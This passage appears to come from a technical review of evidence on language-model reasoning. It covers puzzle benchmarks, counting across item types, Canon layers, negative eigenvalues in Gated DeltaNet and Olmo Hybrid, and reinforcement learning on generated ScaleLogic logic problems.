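The difficult moves mostly differed between models, so the puzzle alone doesn't make them difficult. Pushkin and Abbé overcame many of them by having the model work out eight moves at once when its first answers differed. With this method, o4-mini solved 76 per cent of the puzzles with 13 checkers on each side, a size at which plain move-by-move prompting failed. GPT-5.2 solved 80 per cent of those with 17 on each side, which take 323 moves.

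These results are strong evidence against a fixed barrier, because the models' weights stayed the same and only the prompting changed. They also show that "small random errors" doesn't describe every mistake, since some are systematic and a model will repeat them however often it tries.

### Newer models on the same puzzles

In *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) repeated the Apple experiment with nine puzzles and six reasoning models, including Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2. Each puzzle had levels of rising difficulty.

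Every model solved the first two levels of Tower of Hanoi, but only Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 avoided collapse at level 4. In a puzzle about measuring water with two jugs, only Gemini 3 Pro passed level 4, and no model passed level 5. When the task was to find true and false values that satisfy a logical formula, most models failed from level 3 on, but GPT-5 Pro solved the problems up to level 6.

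How suddenly a model's accuracy falls as puzzles grow can't show whether it is following an algorithm or matching patterns. Utsho and colleagues expected a gradual decline from a model that follows an algorithm and a sudden collapse from one that matches patterns. But as they note in the same paper, a small error rate per move leads to a sharp collapse even when the model follows the right algorithm, because its chance of getting every move right is its success rate per move raised to the power of the number of moves.

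The ranking of the models is more informative. GPT-5 Pro was far ahead on logical formulas but collapsed at level 4 of Tower of Hanoi. If all nine puzzles measured one general ability to reason, the ranking should be more stable from puzzle to puzzle.

Newer models have since replaced the ones in these tests and may well fail only at larger sizes. They probably still fail at some size, since the frontier models tested on StateBench, described earlier, lost track of long sequences of updates.

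*BeyondBench* (Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) dealt with two of Lawsen's objections. The benchmark generates new problems for 44 tasks, uses a solver to make sure each problem has a solution, and shrinks any problem whose answer might not fit into the model's output. For a model limited to 32,000 tokens, the largest Tower of Hanoi problem has eight disks, and listing its moves takes about 3,060 tokens.

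Models still failed often. On the hardest group of tasks, which includes Tower of Hanoi, Sudoku and logic grids, Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 56 per cent, Qwen2.5-72B 33 per cent and Llama-3.3-70B 27 per cent. Without tools such as code execution, GPT-5's overall accuracy fell by 16.8 per cent and the much smaller GPT-5-nano's fell by 44 per cent.

Impossible puzzles and a lack of space therefore don't explain all the failures. But the percentages describe models from 2024 and 2025, and they depend on the puzzle sizes the designers chose. The same model would score higher on slightly smaller puzzles.

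### Counting cities and counting chemicals

An algorithm for counting works the same way whatever the items are. Ríos-García, Alampara and Jablonka (2026), in *Semantic Content Determines Algorithmic Performance*, tested whether this holds for language models. They asked four models to count every item in lists of addresses, chemicals, cities, people's names, phone numbers or emojis. The items were separated by vertical bars, and no list contained duplicates.

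The gap between each model's accuracy on its best and worst kinds of item was 41 percentage points for o3, 24 for Claude Sonnet 4, 14 for DeepSeek V3 and 6 for Kimi K2. Some gap would appear by chance alone, so the two smaller gaps are weak evidence, but chance is unlikely to explain o3's 41 points.

Several controls rule out simple causes:

- **Length:** when all lists had the same number of tokens, every model still had a gap of more than 25 points.
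- **Item boundaries:** naming the separator or putting tags around each item hardly changed the gap for o3 and Claude. Most models were also much better at adding such tags themselves than at counting.
- **Effort:** more reasoning tended to widen o3's gap and barely affected its accuracy.

Scrambling the tokens inside each item also changed the scores, although the number of items stayed the same. Ríos-García and colleagues take this as proof that meaning matters. But a scrambled address is also a very unusual string, so familiarity may matter as much as meaning. Either way, the scores depend on something a counting algorithm would ignore. Fine-tuning on data unrelated to counting also changed which items a model counted well.

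Scores can differ just as much between closely related procedures. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reason Structurally?*, gave models a series of operations on a data structure and asked for the final contents. A stack returns the newest item first, while a queue returns the oldest first. An LRU cache holds a limited number of items and drops the one unused for the longest time. The table shows the share of correct answers for two models.

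| Model | Stack | Queue | LRU cache |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.85 |

DeepSeek-R1 would seem far better at keeping track of stored items if tested only on stacks, but far worse if tested only on caches. The models also had trouble when the researchers turned the tasks into realistic stories, such as one about clinic appointments.

A score on a single puzzle describes one procedure, tested at certain sizes with particular items and in a particular format. A researcher who claims that a model can count should show that it counts several kinds of things. The best evidence that a model can't plan is failure on puzzles with short solutions. River Crossing with three pairs is a more useful test than Tower of Hanoi with ten disks, where a model may apply the right procedure and still make an error at move 600.

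### Open problems in mathematics

In the eighteen months after the Apple paper, AI systems solved problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. djbinder's LessWrong post *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026) found that 32 of the 100 open problems mentioned most often in papers were solved within six months, more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025. Only about a fifth of the AI results among the top 300 problems were counterexamples, so the systems did much more than search for exceptions.

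This record is hard to reconcile with a general barrier to reasoning of the kind that Shojaee and colleagues suggested, but it is compatible with a tendency to slip in long procedures. The ten-disk Tower of Hanoi requires 1,023 correct moves in one attempt. In mathematics research, a system can discard a failed proof, repair a faulty step or start again, and it needs to succeed only once. If one attempt in a hundred works and a proof checker can identify it, 500 independent attempts will produce at least one valid proof more than 99 per cent of the time.

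The systems behind these results write out long chains of reasoning, and they often use tools or many agents working together, so their success doesn't contradict the limits on what a model can compute in a single forward pass.

Models that can solve an open problem may also be unreliable on easy ones. In *Humanity's First Exam* (November 2026), Kelly and colleagues at Google tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy. The best five got between 96 and 98 per cent right on one try. Their average fell to 86 per cent when they had to answer correctly every time, over repeated tries and slightly altered versions of the question. Almost three quarters of the wrong answers involved visual perception, where extra reasoning helped much less than it did with text.

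Kelly and colleagues argue that ordinary benchmarks measure the best a model can do and hide how badly it can fail. They started from questions that some model had got wrong, so the models are probably more reliable on easy questions in general than on the ones they tested. But as with the long lists of moves, even a small failure rate adds up when steps depend on one another, unless something catches the mistakes along the way.

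## Do designs and training methods that win on synthetic tasks also win at scale?

Some designs and training methods that win on synthetic tasks also win at scale, but usually by a smaller margin, and synthetic results can lead researchers to credit the wrong feature of a design. One permutation task ranked language models in almost exactly the reverse order. Training on generated logic problems has raised large models' scores on ordinary mathematics, although longer answers may explain part of that gain.

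### Five tasks for comparing designs

Allen-Zhu's tasks exclude copying, long addition and length generalisation. They also require the network to answer without written steps. Allen-Zhu argues that a model that takes 4 internal steps for each of 8 written steps completes 32 in total, but only the number of internal steps per written step depends on its design.

The last column of the table shows what an ordinary transformer gained from Canon layers, the design that came out of these comparisons.

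| Task | What the network must do | Gain from Canon layers |
|---|---|---|
| Depo | follow a chain of up to 16 links | chains 2 to 4 times as long |
| Brevo | list everything that a given item depends on | about 30% more items |
| Capo | store facts from invented biographies | 10–15% more facts |
| Mano | work out nested expressions modulo 23 | expressions 30% longer |
| Lano | write sequences that obey an artificial grammar | grammars roughly twice as hard |

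Most of the networks had 8 or 12 layers, and every design trained on the same examples for the same number of steps. The scores therefore show how quickly each design learns a skill, and a design with a low score might still learn it with more training.

### Canon layers

Suppose a text contains "Anna 7" and later "Anna" again, and the network should now predict 7. Normally, one attention layer copies "Anna" to the position of the 7, and a second layer then finds that position. Looking up the first "Anna" wouldn't work, because the vector there was computed before the 7 appeared.

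A Canon layer does the copying more cheaply, by adding the vectors of the last few tokens to the current one:

h′(t) = h(t) + w₀h(t) + w₁h(t − 1) + w₂h(t − 2) + w₃h(t − 3)

Here h(t) is the vector at position t, and training sets a separate weight for each entry of each vector. A Canon layer can go in four places in a transformer layer. Using all four increases a small network's parameter count by less than half a per cent, though Allen-Zhu's unoptimised code ran 12 to 21 per cent slower in a 1.3-billion-parameter model.

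Saving one attention layer can't explain why Canon layers let the network follow chains up to four times as long, because adding them to the first block alone gave only a small part of the gain. In some runs, the network learned single links no faster with Canon layers but learned longer chains much faster. Allen-Zhu's explanation is that a network learns long chains by building on shorter ones, and that Canon layers give the training signal a direct route back to earlier tokens. An ordinary transformer could learn the same chains with enough training.

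### How much of this appeared in real pretraining

Allen-Zhu then pretrained 1.3-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens of ordinary text, and several broad findings from the synthetic tasks held. Canon layers brought transformers without position information up to the level of those with rotary embeddings. They also made gated linear attention, a simple recurrent design, outperform the better-known Mamba2. A recurrent layer carries a fixed-size memory from token to token, while attention can look back at every earlier token. The recurrent models were again worse than transformers at retrieving details from a text.

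Experiments on the synthetic tasks had also helped explain Mamba2's success, part of which comes from a small component built into its layers that mixes neighbouring tokens, much as a Canon layer does. When Allen-Zhu removed this component, Mamba2 dropped to the level of plain gated linear attention on both the synthetic tasks and real text. Anyone comparing the models without accounting for the component would have credited the gain to the rest of Mamba2's design.

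Adding Canon layers to transformers with rotary embeddings had produced the largest gain on synthetic tasks, multiplying the length of the chains they could follow, but at this scale they performed about equally well with and without the layers. However, all the models were still guessing on the two-step birth-year questions, so that test could hardly have shown an advantage in longer reasoning. Allen-Zhu reports that transformers with Canon layers strongly outperformed those without in the larger preliminary runs mentioned earlier.

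Another mismatch is harder to explain by scale. Gated DeltaNet, a recurrent design described below, also has a component that mixes neighbouring tokens. Without it, the model failed at Mano and Lano, but its results after real pretraining hardly changed. Allen-Zhu's explanation is that noise in small-scale pretraining hides the difference. It is equally possible that ordinary text makes little use of what Mano and Lano measure. Only larger runs with and without the component would show which explanation is right.

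### Negative eigenvalues in Gated DeltaNet

Designers of recurrent layers have often used state tracking as their test, especially the permutations of five objects. Those tests led to a small change in Gated DeltaNet, which updates its memory matrix S at each token roughly as follows:

new S = α · S · (I − β k kᵀ) + new information

The number α, between 0 and 1, lets the whole memory fade. I is the identity matrix, which changes nothing, and k is a vector of length 1 that selects one direction in the memory. The matrix in brackets multiplies whatever the memory holds in that direction by 1 − β, which is one of the matrix's eigenvalues, and leaves the other directions unchanged. In the original design, β lies between 0 and 1, so the layer can keep or erase what it has stored in that direction. If β can go up to 2, the eigenvalue can reach −1, and the layer can also flip the sign of what it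 has stored.

Suppose a memory holds the numbers 3 and 7, and an update multiplies it by I − βkkᵀ, with k = (1, −1)/√2. Setting β to 1 turns both numbers into 5, which erases the difference between them. Setting β to 2 swaps them, giving 7 and 3. Any shuffle of five cups can be done as a series of swaps. Tracking parity requires only a sign that flips at each 1 in the input.

Allowing negative eigenvalues makes a large difference in small networks. In *Olmo Hybrid*, Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026) trained networks on short programs that repeatedly swap five variables. A recurrent network with negative eigenvalues stayed nearly perfect through 128 updates. Without them, it scored 22 per cent, close to the 20 per cent expected from guessing, and a network that mixed recurrent and attention layers dropped to 36 per cent. *Non-Commutative State Tracking with Input-Dependent Low-Rank Updates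 in Mamba-3* (2026) also reports better accuracy on five objects with the wider range of β.

*Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs* (Siems, Grazzi and colleagues, 2026) moved the test closer to ordinary language modelling. The networks were trained only to predict the next token in Python sessions that shuffle variables and occasionally print one. DeltaNet, the version without the fading factor α, tracked the variables reliably in all five runs when it could use negative eigenvalues. Neither DeltaNet without them nor a transformer of the same size did so. The researchers traced the skill to one head in layer 12, which kept β close to 2. Limiting β in that head reduced accuracy, but limiting it in any other head of the layer made no difference.

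### Results at 7 billion parameters

Merrill and colleagues built Olmo Hybrid, a 7-billion-parameter model that closely follows the transformer Olmo 3, except that three quarters of its layers are Gated DeltaNet layers with negative eigenvalues. It reached Olmo 3's accuracy on the MMLU exam with 49 per cent fewer training tokens. After the second stage of training, it scored higher than Olmo 3 on mathematics (61.2 against 59.8 per cent), science questions (70.9 against 67.3) and the harder exam MMLU-Pro (43.1 against 36.6).

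The hybrid scored lower than the other model on code after pretraining, at 17.1 against 19.6 per cent, and was less than one point ahead after the second stage. Code is where the theory gives most reason to expect a gain, because programs reassign variables. On RULER, the long-context test, the paper reports a gain of 14.1 points at 64,000 tokens. The gain was only 6 points when both models handled word positions in the same way, so more than half of it came from that difference.

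Olmo Hybrid is therefore good evidence for mixing recurrent and attention layers. It is much weaker evidence for negative eigenvalues, because Olmo 3 has no recurrent layers. To separate the two effects, Merrill and colleagues trained smaller hybrids, with up to about a billion parameters, with and without negative eigenvalues. Both kinds improved with scale in very similar ways, so negative eigenvalues had little visible effect on language modelling, although they decided the results on the synthetic tasks.

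This result is awkward for the theory that Merrill and colleagues offer. They fit the loss of each design to the formula

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β,

where N is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens and the other letters are constants (α and β are unrelated to those in the memory update). With the same exponents for both designs, B was 83.7 for the hybrid and 94.9 for the transformer. At β = 0.22, that difference alone lets the hybrid reach the same value of the last term with about 44 per cent fewer tokens.

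To explain the lower B, Merrill and colleagues treat language modelling as a very large number of small tasks. A design that can express a task exactly needs fewer examples to learn it than one that has to memorise cases one by one, so more expressive designs should learn more from each token. But adding negative eigenvalues should also make a design more expressive, and it didn't produce the expected gain. Merrill and colleagues acknowledge the possible conflict and suggest that Gated DeltaNet may have some other advantage.

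Alternatively, the original design may have been less limited than theorists thought. The proof that it can't compute parity assumes exact arithmetic, but every real network rounds its numbers. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* shows that rounding lets the design solve some problems of this kind without negative eigenvalues. That would not explain the results on five-variable swaps, where the smaller networks clearly needed negative eigenvalues.

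According to Merrill and colleagues, other developers use Gated DeltaNet without negative eigenvalues in Qwen3-Next, Kimi Linear and Qwen 3.5. These recurrent layers need less memory than attention layers, an advantage that doesn't depend on state tracking. For a text of 32,000 tokens, a Gated DeltaNet layer in Olmo Hybrid stores about 1 megabyte, compared with 128 megabytes for a common form of attention layer.

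### Why real code is different

Siems and colleagues describe the benefits of better state tracking on real-world tasks as modest so far, which they attribute to missing information. In a permutation task the input contains every update, but real programs branch on random numbers, hidden settings or the replies of other programs, so the network often can't determine which update took place and has to track several possibilities.

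If a program swaps two variables with probability 0.5 and then prints one of them, each order has probability 0.5 before the print. If the print rules out the swap, a network tracking the order must set the swapped order's probability to 0 and raise the other from 0.5 to 1. A linear recurrence can set the first to 0 but has no simple way to rescale the second. After 20 such swaps and prints, the value that should be 1 has shrunk to about one millionth. A non-linear recurrent network can rescale at every step. This argument covers only the natural way of storing the probabilities in a linear memory, and nobody has shown that this problem is what limits large models on real code.

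### A permutation task that ranked models backwards

*Improved State Mixing in Higher-order and Block Diagonal Linear Recurrent Networks* (Dubinin, Orvieto and Effenberger, 2026) provides the clearest case of a misleading synthetic test. Dubinin and colleagues proposed a recurrent design whose memory is divided into small blocks, with free mixing inside each block. They compared it with older designs on permutations of five objects, then trained language models of about 210 million parameters on 10 billion tokens of web text.

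Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, so lower is better. A perplexity of 20 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing between 20 equally likely tokens. The last column shows accuracy at finding a detail in a long text, where guessing scores 25 per cent.

| Design | Permutations of five (%) | Perplexity on web text | Finding a detail (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
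| LSTM | 100 | 31.6 | 23 |
| Blocks of four | 88 | 20.4 | 28 |
| Mamba2 | 26 | 18.7 | 29 |
| DeltaProduct | 14 | 17.2 | 99 |
| DeltaNet | 14 | 16.6 | 99 |

The design that did best on the permutation task was the worst language model in the table. Dubinin and colleagues explain that perplexity on web text mostly reflects how well a model retrieves things that appeared earlier, and that few tokens depend on a hidden state. DeltaProduct can learn permutations of five when it gets many more examples, so the first column partly measures how quickly a design learns them.

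A synthetic retrieval task would have been no better at predicting how the designs performed after pretraining. All five scored 100 per cent on a small recall test, but after pretraining their scores for finding a detail ranged from 23 to 99 per cent. The recall test was too easy to separate them, which supports Allen-Zhu's rule against shallow tasks.

Dubinin and colleagues argue that richer mixing still helps on tests of structure, such as spotting a faulty anagram. DeltaNet scored 33 per cent on that test and the model with blocks of four scored 61, while guessing would score 50. But the permutation task didn't predict this ranking either, since Mamba2 is poor at permutations and scored 63, while the LSTM is perfect at them and scored 52.

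All these models are small, and the ranking of designs might change with size. But the designs scored nearly the same on the usual common-sense and question-answering benchmarks, so a researcher with a similar budget couldn't have used those benchmarks to correct the choice of design.

### Training on generated logic problems

Generated problems can also be used to train models with reinforcement learning. In *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a generator called ScaleLogic to test whether training on such problems improves reasoning on other tasks.

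ScaleLogic starts from four possible conclusions and works backwards, inventing facts and rules until each conclusion has a proof of the chosen depth. It then breaks three of the proofs by removing or reversing one fact or rule in each. The model sees the shuffled facts and rules and must say which conclusion still follows. The properties have made-up names, so knowledge of the world doesn't help.

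The generator has five levels, each of which adds a kind of rule to the previous level. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, separately on each level and at several proof depths. They then tested it on eight ordinary mathematics and science benchmarks, where it had averaged 49.39 per cent before training. The table shows the factor by which the number of training steps needed grew when proof depth doubled, and the model's best benchmark average.

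| Rule added | Example | Cost of doubling the depth | Best average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| if–then | if Ann is a cat, she is a mammal | 2.1 times | 52.0 |
| and | if Ann has fur and a spine, she is a mammal | 3.2 times | 52.0 |
| not | if Ann is a mammal, she is not a bird | 3.4 times | 53.9 |
| or | if Ann is a pet, she is a cat or a dog | 4.3 times | 56.2 |
| for all | anyone who is a cat is a mammal | 6.1 times | 60.1 |

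The best model at the highest level trained for 414 steps, far more than the models at the lowest, so part of its lead could come from extra training. But when Wang and colleagues compared models after about 100 steps, the gain was still larger at the highest level (6.3 points) than at the lowest (2.3 points).

Training on the highest level roughly doubled accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, from 21.7 to 43.8 per cent. Given eight attempts at each of the 30 problems, the original model solved 12 at least once and the trained model solved 20, so the training did more than make the model consistent on problems it could already sometimes solve. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, average accuracy rose, but the share of questions the model solved at least once in eight attempts fell from 76 to 72 per cent.

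In one of the paper's examples, the model has to count the whole numbers k from −500 to 500 for which log(kx) = 2 log(x + 2) has exactly one real solution. The original model counted only the values for which the resulting quadratic equation has a single root, and answered 2. The trained model also counted every negative k, for which the quadratic has two roots but only one keeps both logarithms defined, and reached the correct answer, 501. It was right in seven of eight attempts, while the original model was right in none. The researchers picked this example, but it shows the kind of case-by-case checking that logic problems could plausibly teach.

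### Better reasoning or longer answers?

The researchers ran several controls on the highest-level problems with a depth of 8. They trained one copy of the model to imitate correct proofs. Two others went through the same reinforcement learning, except that one was rewarded for using the right answer format and the other was rewarded at random.

| Training | Logic problems (%) | Eight benchmarks (%) | Answer length (tokens) |
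|---|---|---|---|
| none | 34.4 | 49.4 | 1,700 |
| imitating proofs | 97.3 | 24.1 | – |
| reward for format | 37.4 | 49.4 | 900 |
| random reward | 32.2 | 48.1 | 1,200 |
| reward for right answers | 90.3 | 55.7 | 5,600 |

Neither practice with the answer format nor reinforcement learning in itself explains the gain. The model copy trained to imitate proofs did best on the logic problems but lost half of its general ability.

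These controls do not rule out answer length as a confound. The last column shows that only the successful model wrote much longer answers, and writing out steps alone helps a great deal on mathematics. Qwen3-4B also has a long-reasoning mode, which the researchers had switched off. The logic problems may have taught the model new ways to reason, or they may mainly have restored its existing habit of long reasoning. The higher levels probably also encourage longer answers, so length could account for some of the difference between levels. A fair test would let the original model reason for about 5,600 tokens before it answers, or penalise long answers during training.

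There is some evidence that the extra text contains real reasoning. Wang and colleagues used a theorem prover to check the trained model's correct answers to logic problems, and found that 94.6 per cent of the statements in those answers followed from the given facts. The model had received no reward for correct intermediate steps.

The benchmarks are public, so Qwen3 may have seen some of their problems in pretraining. Training on ScaleLogic can't have exposed it to more of them, because ScaleLogic's problems contain only invented properties. Every control started from the same model, so memorised answers alone can't explain why only one kind of reward helped. They could still inflate the gain if longer reasoning helps the model recall partly memorised solutions. Testing on problems written after the model's release would rule this out.

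It is unknown whether the benefit for ordinary mathematics extends beyond the Qwen family. Qwen3-8B improved by a similar amount, from 50.9 to 60.5 per cent. With Ministral 3, a model from another developer, the researchers tested only how the amount of training needed grows with depth, and only for the three simplest levels.

Other groups have trained models on knights-and-knaves puzzles, graph problems and mixed collections of puzzles. Wang and colleagues compared ScaleLogic with one such method, SATURN (2025), which generates 3-SAT formulas, using the same base model and reinforcement learning for both. The benchmark average was 54.1 per cent after 105 steps on the largest formulas, compared with 55.7 after 98 steps of ScaleLogic. At this stage, 3-SAT, an older and simpler kind of puzzle, had produced three quarters of the gain that ScaleLogic had. Larger formulas brought no further improvement,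 whereas deeper ScaleLogic proofs did. But 3-SAT also beat the best results from ScaleLogic's two lowest levels, so a purpose-built generator does not guarantee a larger benefit.

### Failure at three times the training depth

The trained models solved proofs deeper than any they had trained on, but those trained to depths of 12 and 14 fell to chance (25 per cent) at about three times their training depth. For this test, the researchers raised the answer limit to 32,768 tokens to leave room for longer proofs. The trained 4-billion-parameter model scored 40 per cent at depth 28. Of six widely used larger models, none of which had trained on ScaleLogic, only the 397-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 matched that score.

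Wang and colleagues conclude that language models' weakness in long reasoning isn't fundamental to their architecture. The results support this for the depths they tested, because every increase in training depth extended the range of proofs the model could solve. But the number of training steps needed rises about sixfold with each doubling of depth. If that trend continued, training to depth 28 at the highest level would take about 2,500 steps instead of 414. Starting with shallow proofs and gradually adding deeper ones would reduce the increase to about fivefold per doubling.
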